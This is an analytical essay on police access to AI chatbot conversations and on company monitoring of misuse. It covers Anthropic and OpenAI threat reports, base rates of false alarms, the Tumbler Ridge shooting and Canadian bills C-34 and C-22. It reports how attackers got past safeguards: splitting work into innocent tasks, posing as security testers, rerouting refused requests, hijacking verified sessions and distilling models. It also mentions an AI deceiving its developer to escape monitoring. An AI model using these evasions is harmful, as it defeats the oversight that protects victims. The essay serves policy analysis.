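The ruling may not help Chatrie, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unconstitutional because Google and the police narrowed the list with no judge supervising the later steps. In dissent, Justice Alito pointed out that Google now keeps location histories on users' own devices, so the police can no longer make this request to the company. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the police can write a valid geofence warrant at all, and that the ruling may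 affect warrants for the names of everyone who searched for certain words online.

A demand that an AI company identify every user who asked about a particular toxin would be much like those search-engine warrants. The majority compared location histories to e-mails, documents and photographs, which a person reasonably regards as private even when a company stores them. A conversation with a chatbot seems at least as private as a calendar. If lower courts agree, the police will need a warrant for such a demand, and the judge will have to decide whether asking a question can justify identifying everyone who asked it. The ruling does not prevent an AI company from searching its own records and volunteering a name. It also does little to protect foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not cover.

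### From phone records to AI conversations

The failure of the phone-records programme does not prove that monitoring AI use would fail. Call records show who contacted whom, and a lone attacker may contact nobody but might describe the whole plan to a chatbot, which makes AI conversations more like the e-mail that exposed Zazi. But the NSA found that e-mail because it already had a reason to watch the courier. A scan of all AI conversations begins without a known suspect, and because real attackers are so rare, most of the people it flags may be innocent. The successes of Section 702 therefore support following up known dangers more than they support scanning everyone.

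Monitoring AI use would also be more intrusive than collecting phone records. The Board judged that five years of phone records, even without the content of the calls, revealed enough to endanger journalists' sources and discourage lawful political activity. An AI company's records include the conversations themselves, which often contain the user's reasoning, drafts and doubts.

The US government may already be able to obtain some of these records. The 2024 law extended the duty to assist with Section 702 collection to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. An American AI company that stores its customers' conversations plausibly qualifies. If so, the government could demand the chats of a foreign target abroad without a judge approving that individual target, for as long as the current court approvals last.

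AI also poses a problem for the safeguards. Section 215, Section 702 and the European court's conditions all assume that a machine collects or filters data and a person then decides whom to look at. The rules govern that decision by requiring the analyst to have a reason, a supervisor to approve it, and an auditor to check it later. But a language model can read every message as it arrives and produce a list of worrying people without anyone typing in a name. The NSA's alert list was a crude version of this, and it ran for years outside a rule written for human searches.

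If a model scanned the conversations, the number of searches would no longer measure the intrusion. An agency could use a model to scan 100 million conversations, have its staff open ten, and truthfully report ten searches. AI monitoring therefore needs outside approval earlier, when someone instructs the model what to look for. In the British case, the court objected that the warrant applications did not include even the categories of selectors. An instruction such as "report anyone who may be planning violence" is also a selector, and a far broader one than an e-mail address.

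## How Anthropic and other AI companies look for cyberattack and weapons work

Anthropic and OpenAI already carry out delegated monitoring of their users to find people who are planning cyberattacks or developing weapons. A state that wanted to monitor AI use would probably build on this work, because the companies have the detection tools, the investigators and the users' conversations.

### From an automated flag to a ban

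Monitoring begins with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as ordinary chemistry and possible weapons work. A classifier can check every message without a person reading any of them. Some classifiers stop the model from answering, and others only flag the account. Anthropic also uses probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

Classifiers have trouble detecting a large project split into small, innocent-looking tasks. The hackers in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) exploited this by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's systems eventually detected them because the activity went on for so long.

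Companies therefore also group accounts that seem to belong to the same people, such as accounts that share internet infrastructure or behave alike. Grouping lets a company shut down a whole operation, but it also extends suspicion from one account to the others in its group. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building attack drones, and eight of those accounts had done only ordinary freelance work.

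A flag can lead to a wider investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further. No judge has to approve such an investigation, and the investigators work for the company whose rules they enforce.

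Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them. Its staff used Claude extensively to analyse the data, so AI helps with human review as well as the first scan.

The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Some users in its weapons and biology cases were in countries where it does not offer Claude, so it could ban them without proving their work was dangerous. Bans do not always last. The chikungunya request came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models, and the platform's operator was using Claude again within days.

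Finally, the company decides whom to tell. Anthropic shares information with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", but it usually doesn't say which agency it told or what it shared. It also has to choose which authorities to trust, since some of the misuse it finds is by governments. Tips between companies are useful because attackers move between services. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya. But if one company wrongly flags an innocent person, other companies can repeat the mistake.

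### Cyberattacks and conventional weapons

Anthropic began to uncover the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. A group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and told the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. Claude sometimes hampered the hackers by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

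In September 2026 Anthropic described five more cyber operations at length, along with six cases of work on conventional weapons. It had shut all of them down between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Users | What they wanted | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Documents from Ukrainian and European governments and from drone makers | Took mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
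| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Customer data to use for extortion | Took more than a terabyte from one technology company, and data on about 200 organisations through another |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Unknown software flaws, and intelligence on foreign governments | Broke into a retailer and an education company, and found over a dozen possible flaws in a month |
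| Russian-speaking criminals | Ransom money, then access to an unreleased Claude model | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim and attacked about 30 AI companies, but never reached the model |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Personal data on people in a European political movement | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a searchable database of names |
| Group in northern Yemen | Software for guided rockets and ballistic missiles | Fired a test rocket, which apparently failed |
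| User in China | A system to intercept torpedoes | Wrote a proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the control software |
| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of drones that choose and attack targets | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| Military researcher in China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Built 12 versions, with simulated targets in Taiwan |
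| Buyer at a Moscow design bureau | Goods for Russian defence customers, despite European export controls | Arranged intermediaries and drafted purchase documents |
| Defence writer in China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons | Produced a 23-page report for senior officials |

Each of the five groups of hackers had broken into at least one victim's systems before Anthropic shut them out. Monitoring probably cut the attacks short, but it did not prevent them. Nobody can say how much more the hackers would have stolen, and some could have continued with another company's model.

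Anthropic contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims about the ShinyHunters affiliates. It shared information about the Yemeni group with government and industry partners, and told other AI companies when weapons developers were also using their services. For most of the other cases, it has publicly given only its general statement about sharing information.

OpenAI's recent reports have been about propaganda. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI shared information on both with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts, probably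 from China, whose posts attracted almost no attention.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is older but more useful on hacking. It describes Russian-speaking criminals developing password-stealing software, Korean-language accounts working on malware, and Chinese-language accounts preparing phishing messages. These users mostly added ChatGPT to methods they already had. The operations Anthropic described a year later often relied on AI to carry out the attack itself, so the companies may now have much less time to notice an attack.

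### Biology cases

Anthropic also published five biology cases that show how hard it is to recognise weapons work. All the users seem to have been working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The chikungunya researchers' platform responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Claude later helped edit written results from the same research, which showed that the project had gone beyond a funding application. Anthropic reported the case to government authorities and the other AI companies involved.

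In the second case, a researcher spent weeks discussing how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. The plans were at an early stage, but the research group probably had samples of the virus.

Claude gave more help in the third case. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 wrote a user's entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is also useful to someone trying to strengthen the virus.

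The other two researchers designed toxins and venom molecules, mostly for medical purposes, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, and a broader filter would also have blocked much ordinary medical work.

None of the eleven weapons and biology cases involves a lone person planning a mass killing, the danger that advocates of monitoring everyone cite most often. Such people may be too rare to appear, the refusals may have deterred them, or Anthropic may have missed them. Anthropic published only the most notable cases it found, so they can't show which explanation is right.

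### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the technical evidence. Anthropic publishes internet addresses and domain names that hackers used, so security teams can look for them in their own records. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian spies' methods in July 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that the Korean-language accounts resembled activity that the security firm Trellix had linked to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. For the Chinese-language accounts, OpenAI (2025) matched an e-mail address to one that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

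The conversations remain private, which protects users but means outsiders cannot judge how much the AI helped or whether the company has identified the right culprit. The biology cases are the hardest to check, because Anthropic left out almost every detail another scientist would need. It had good reasons, including the safety of people who may be innocent.

Attribution is a particular problem when the company accuses a competitor. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI linked part of a campaign to copy its models to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not offer hard evidence. Anthropic has made similar accusations against Moonshot. The two American companies may well be right, but both would gain if governments acted against their rival.

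The reports also cannot show how many attackers the companies missed. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and not all of that. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their conversations, and the platform in the chikungunya case used such an arrangement to hide its content. A state that relied on the companies' counts of people caught would therefore not know how many attackers there were in total.

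### A thousand plotters among a billion users

Suppose that an AI service has a billion users and that 1,000 of them are planning a serious attack. The base rate, the share of users who are dangerous, is then one in a million. Suppose also that a classifier flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. This would be an excellent classifier, but it would produce

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 true alarms

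999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999 false alarms

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be a plotter.

A second check could help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 980 of the 990 plotters and only 1,000 of the 999,999 innocent users. Nearly half of the people left on the list would be plotters.

Real checks share many of their mistakes because they use the same evidence. If one classifier wrongly flags a novelist who asks how a character might poison a reservoir, or a security tester who asks how to break into a network, a second classifier will flag them for the same reason, and perhaps a human reviewer will too. Even a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit of a second check. The checks also miss some of the same cases, since a plotter who poses convincingly as a vaccine researcher may get past both.

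| Checks | Plotters flagged | Innocent users flagged | Innocent users per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 990 | 999,999 | 1,010 |
| Second check, fully independent | 980 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second check repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 100,000 | 102 |
| Second check repeats half of them | 980 | 500,000 | 510 |

A second check is more independent if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. In the chikungunya case, the classifier reacted to the subject of the request, while the investigators also considered where the research would take place. A purchase of dangerous materials or a warning from a relative would be even more independent, because it would not come from the conversation.

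The example is generous to the classifier in another way, since it assumes that each user gets one verdict. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each conversation, and every user had 100 conversations a year with unrelated errors, the share of innocent users flagged at least once would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

or about 95 million people. In practice the total would be lower, because many of the errors would fall on the same people.

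Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with state institutions in adversarial countries. Dangerous work should be far more common there than in the general public's conversations, but most of the about 35 research projects Anthropic found were ordinary civilian science.

Stolen accounts create another kind of false positive. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's cases used access keys they had stolen from its customers, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If a company had given the police the account holder's details without investigating further, it would have identified the victim of the theft.

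A large AI company could easily afford to check all these alarms. At ten minutes each, a million alarms would keep fewer than 100 full-time reviewers busy for a year. The more serious problem is the harm to the million innocent people whose conversations a stranger reads, which depends on what happens next. A blocked answer is a nuisance that the user can often get around by explaining the question, but a police visit may lead to someone losing a job or a visa. The same classifier can therefore be accurate enough to justify refusing a request but far too inaccurate to justify giving someone's name to the police.

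### Verified access to the strongest models

Companies can reduce the number of people they need to watch by limiting dangerous capabilities to users whose identity they have checked. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI wanted defenders to have wider access and offered access to people and firms that passed its checks.

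OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, how risky their request is, what they intend to do and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may work only on systems they have permission to test. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds that they must sign binding agreements and accept continuous monitoring. Since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal.

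A user's level of access can greatly affect which requests a model answers. In one test that it-daily describes, OpenAI's standard GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5% of sensitive cyber requests, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved defenders, answered 57.3%.

Verified access also greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If only 100,000 people could use a model's most dangerous skills, the classifier in the example would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Those users would have knowingly agreed to the monitoring in exchange for a more capable tool. Like Mill's register of poisons, verified access burdens only people who want something dangerous.

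Anthropic similarly argues that companies should offer advanced biological skills only to trusted users, because a classifier cannot reliably tell a drug developer from a weapons developer when both ask the same technical questions. But an identity check does not establish what a user intends. The bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and a scientist with similar credentials in an approved country might well have passed the check.

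Criminals also try to get around the checks. One group described in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing a genuine identity check for another service and then took over the verified session. OpenAI's hardware keys should make some of these thefts harder.

The main objection to verified access is that it may exclude people who have an honest purpose but little to show a reviewer, such as students, hobbyists and small charities. A company that favours applicants who can strengthen the whole field will also tend to favour large firms. Locke's objection to rules made by a body the public did not choose also applies here. The objection would be weaker if the company published its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside it.

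### What the law makes companies report

Most of this reporting to governments is voluntary. The main American laws written for advanced AI require reports about serious failures and disasters, but not about suspicious users.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

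1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

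The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

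If a man asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent, and the company blocks the request and bans him, SB 53 requires no report, because nobody was harmed and the model did what its developer intended. The law probably wouldn't have required a report on the 2025 espionage campaign either, because Anthropic reported no deaths or damage on that scale and people approved the main steps of the attack.

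New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also requires developers to report incidents but gives them more time.

These laws are easier to justify than a duty to report people. The state learns about dangerous products without having to collect anyone's conversations, and companies have no reason to refer innocent users, such as novelists, to the police. But the laws don't cover cases where a company knows about a dangerous person before any harm has occurred. The company can then decide for itself whether to tell the authorities, a freedom that Canadian legislators are reconsidering after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

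### Models that no company can watch

The monitoring described so far works only when users send their messages to a company. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids it, and can also undo much of the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI found that open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so company monitoring can do little more than delay a determined attacker.

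Some users already combine monitored and unmonitored tools. The Chinese researcher who built the radar-jamming software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that did not need Claude, so it could continue part of its work after the ban. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes how attackers may use several companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company may then see only a part that looks innocent.

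Skills can also pass from a monitored model to an unmonitored one through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber or biology skills even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer with those skills. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the risk is real whenever a developer publishes a distilled model.

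Company monitoring still has some use despite these escape routes. The spies, thieves and weapons developers in Anthropic's report used Claude even though they had alternatives, presumably because it was better or more convenient. Many criminals are also careless, and catching them protects their victims.

But the people who leave for private models will tend to be those who have the most to hide and know how to do it. If a government required companies to refer many more users to the police, these people would have an even stronger reason to leave, while most ordinary users would stay. The scans would then intrude on about as many innocent people as before, with fewer dangerous users left to find.

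## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and Canada's bills on AI companies and the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier for violent conversations but decided not to tell the police. Her case is now the strongest argument for making AI companies report dangerous users. She used guns, but the rules Canada is considering cover any threat to life, so they would also apply to a user who planned to release a virus or shut down a hospital's computers.

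### A ban without a warning

On 8 December 2026 a California court unsealed long excerpts from Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. They appear in a complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife, an educational assistant, died in the shooting. McIntyre (2026), in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT*, reports that in December 2024 Van Rootselaar was asking for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025 she was discussing a hypothetical attack on West Edmonton Mall and asking about its security. ChatGPT refused and told her it was ending the conversation, but when she persisted it produced 67 more replies in the same thread, some about how the police might respond to a shooting. Days later she described a plan to attack Brookfield Place in Calgary with a rifle and a van full of explosives.

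OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules. Staff also debated contacting the Canadian authorities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). A news report in the AI Incident Database says the company's leaders decided against it because her activity did not amount to a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account, but she also used a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

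Stacey's complaint, one of 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also alleges that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar fix the gun she used. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter displayed ‘threat enhancers’ used by FBI* (2026) reports a further claim that her conversations contained many of the warning signs the FBI uses to assess threats. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits.

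If the excerpts are accurate, OpenAI's reviewers could have seen real targets and specific weapons, but perhaps no date. An attack more than seven months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so the company may have applied its threshold correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill. The same threshold would suit biological weapons even less, because making one takes months of preparation. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had time to interview her and look for weapons, but to prevent the attack they would also have had to take the conversations seriously and keep watching her after the first visit.

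### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to him that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI could treat the risk as imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised to improve how it detects banned users who return and, at the ministers' request, to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

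O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, and so before the shooting. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a better rule in time but not to have applied it to accounts it had already banned. The Logic reported that Solomon asked the company the following week to review the messages it had flagged in the previous year, and that he said Altman had told him such reviews were under way. A company that lowers its threshold should review its earlier flags without a minister asking.

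OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes what now happens when staff who read a flagged conversation see signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the case against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

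The wording of OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police has hardly changed, so whether a user is referred depends almost entirely on how reviewers interpret "imminent". Nobody outside OpenAI approves the decision to give the police a name. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a referral.

### Anthropic's report of a Florida user

In September 2026 Anthropic did report a user to the police. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts the case from the arrest report. Early on 26 September a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately, and about 20 hours later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers judged them serious, and the company told the police,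 who arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison.

The messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's old threshold. Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose a user's information without a legal order if it believes that an emergency may cause imminent physical harm and that disclosure may prevent the harm. On the public facts, the decision to disclose was reasonable. But nobody outside the case can tell whether the woman would have attacked anyone, so the case is weak evidence that referrals prevent violence.

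According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), she told deputies that she used Claude like a "diary". The charge was based on what she wrote to the chatbot, and a court may have to decide whether someone makes a threat by writing something that she expects nobody to read. Besides sending an officer to check on someone, a referral can therefore give prosecutors evidence of an offence that nobody would have known about if the company had not read the conversation. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware headline linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

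### What Bill C-34 would require

Pressure on the Canadian government grew through 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. The province prepared to sue OpenAI, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). Its attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant a new bill or one already before Parliament.

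The government introduced the existing bill, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) covers social media and chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, including friendship or therapy. It would apply to chatbots with more users than a number set by regulation, and to smaller ones that the government designates as risky. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce it. The bill does not currently require companies to report dangerous users to the police, but one provision could lead to such a duty.

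| Section | What it would do | Duty to report a user to the police? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Confirms that companies need not search their services for harmful content | No |
| 17 | Requires the Commission to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | No, the guidelines are advice |
| 51 | Requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to crisis services | No |
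| 52 | Requires companies to take any further steps that regulations set for the same situation | Not yet, but a regulation could create one |
| 58 | Requires companies to disclose how they decide whether to notify the police, and how often they do | No |

Section 51 also applies to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. The service it directs them to must be immediately available and let them talk to a human. Interruption could matter because ChatGPT went on to give 67 more replies about the mall. But a user who called the attack hypothetical might not trigger the duty, because the section applies only when someone expresses an intention.

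Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill does not define suitable crisis services, which might include the RCMP. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but section 51 directs users to a service without sending their names, and they can still decide not to call.

Section 58 makes each company submit a "digital safety plan" to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the company's criteria and processes for going to the police, "if any", so a company with none could comply by saying so. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything else about the notifications that could prejudice an investigation. The company can also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical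 information.

These disclosures resemble what Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, recommended soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that a minister should not need a meeting with executives to learn a company's safety policy, and called for published standards and yearly totals. The totals would show whether companies were referring more people, but not whether the police found any danger, because section 58 does not require data on outcomes. Without that data, nobody can tell whether a referral threshold is too low.

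The guidelines under section 17 are advisory, but they could still put pressure on companies, because a company that ignored them before a killing would expect the victims' lawyers to quote them in court. They concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. In Canadian law, suspicion requires a reasonable possibility rather than the probability needed for belief. That standard is much lower than OpenAI's, which requires the risk to be imminent and credible. The Commission could, however, recommend reports in narrower circumstances.

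Section 52 is the most likely source of a binding duty. Its wording is broad enough for the Commission to require companies to notify the police whenever a user expresses an intention to kill. The Commission would have to consider privacy rights, publish a draft and invite comments, but Parliament would not have to vote. The bill requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner, a federal watchdog, before it issues advisory guidelines under section 17, and to explain any refusal to follow the watchdog's recommendations. It has no such requirement for regulations under section 52, so a binding duty to report could get a weaker privacy review than the advisory guidelines. Companies that defied a Commission order would risk a fine of up to 5% of their worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever was greater.

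The bill also exempts private messaging features from the duties it places on social media companies, but it does not exempt conversations with chatbots. Someone who confides violent thoughts to a friend by private message would therefore have more protection than someone who confides them to ChatGPT.

Geist raised the wider problem of unfinished rules when he testified to the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 of them to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, told the same committee that he was open to amendments and defended the bill by citing Tumbler Ridge. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expects the main fights to be over an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech.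 Amendments will follow in the new year, and the government has a majority. A duty to report users to the police would affect far more private conversations than a rule about hateful posts, so Parliament should write any such duty itself.

### What Bill C-22 would let the state demand

Bill C-34 concerns information that companies find themselves and may pass on. Bill C-22 concerns "lawful access", the rules under which the authorities can obtain information from companies and require them to make their systems accessible. Bill C-22 reached a Senate committee in early November 2026.

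The bill applies to any "electronic service provider" that serves people in Canada or does business there. An electronic service includes almost anything that creates, stores, processes or transmits digital information, which plainly describes a chatbot. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged the wording was broader than in any comparable country they had examined and could cover AI services. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, called the term "deliberately broad". He told senators that the core providers were telecommunications, satellite and social media companies, and that the government did not immediately plan to go beyond these but wanted to be able to.

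That assurance does not bind a later minister. The bill lets the minister issue orders to any electronic service provider, including those outside the core group. Pettit would object to this power even if no minister ever used it.

The bill also creates a production order, which is a court order to hand over records, for subscriber information held by any service provider. If OpenAI told the police about a threatening conversation from an account with no real name, the police could use such an order to find out who paid for the account, which would be targeted monitoring. An order to build access into a company's systems is harder to justify, since it affects every customer's security before anyone is under suspicion.

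OpenAI already gives governments users' information in response to valid legal process, or when it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These figures don't include the cases where OpenAI went to the police, which are the ones that the new threshold affects.

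### Three thresholds compared

A company or a legislature can choose among three broad thresholds for referring people to the police. Under the strictest, the company refers only people who seem about to attack. Under a credible-risk threshold, it refers people who seem both willing and able to attack, even if they give no date. Under the loosest, it refers people on any suspicion.

| Threshold | Whom it would catch | Whom it would miss | Innocent people most at risk |
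|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat | A user who writes that an attack is about to happen | A user who prepares for months, as Van Rootselaar apparently did | People who make furious threats they don't mean |
| Credible risk | Also a user who keeps returning to a real target and a means of attacking it | A plotter who hides the purpose of each question | People whose fiction or violent thoughts resemble a plan |
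| Any suspicion | Also users who sound angry, obsessed or unusually curious | A careful plotter, or one who uses a private model | Novelists, researchers, victims of violence and people in distress |

An invented example shows how looser thresholds can expose many more innocent people to the police for each extra attacker caught. Suppose the strictest threshold would lead to 20 people being referred to the police in a year, including four real attackers. The credible-risk threshold would lead to 400 referrals, including seven attackers, and the loosest to 10,000, including eight. Moving from the strictest threshold to the credible-risk one would catch three more attackers and expose 377 more innocent people, or about 126 for each extra attacker. Moving to the loosest would catch one more attacker and expose another 9,599 innocent people. The real numbers are unknown, but a similar pattern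 is likely because dangerous users are very rare and a sensible reviewer refers the most alarming cases first.

The credible-risk threshold is the best of the three for planned violence. It drops the condition that failed in June 2025 but still requires evidence about a particular person. It would do less against biological weapons and cyberattacks, because a weapons maker could ask only technical questions, while Van Rootselaar and the woman in Florida wrote openly about killing. A duty that Canada designed around school shootings would mostly produce reports of threatened shootings.

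### Missed warnings and defensive reports

The argument for a duty to report begins with the eight people who died. OpenAI had access to the conversations and employed trained reviewers. Some of its staff wanted to call the police, but its leaders chose a rule that kept the police uninformed. Companies also have a commercial reason not to report customers, who may leave if they expect to be reported. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues for enforceable obligations because companies' voluntary promises after the shooting lacked detail. A law would also replace companies' separate reporting thresholds with a public one that voters could change.

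Other professions already limit confidentiality in this way. In 1976 California's highest court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that even a lawyer's duty of secrecy may give way when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger. If lawyers and therapists may have to break a confidence to save a life, chatbot companies probably should sometimes have to as well.

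But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger. A legal duty would also make the company more afraid of missing a killer than of reporting a harmless person. It may face a huge fine, lawsuits and public anger if it misses a killer, while most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the person reported. A cautious company would refer anyone it had doubts about, and the police would have less time for each report. The 41 lawsuits already push companies to report more people, even without a new law.

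Mandatory reporting can produce a large number of reports. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Those reports may be well founded, because software can match an image against a database of known illegal ones. No similar database exists for intentions, and a reviewer often cannot tell whether a violent paragraph is a plan, a story or venting.

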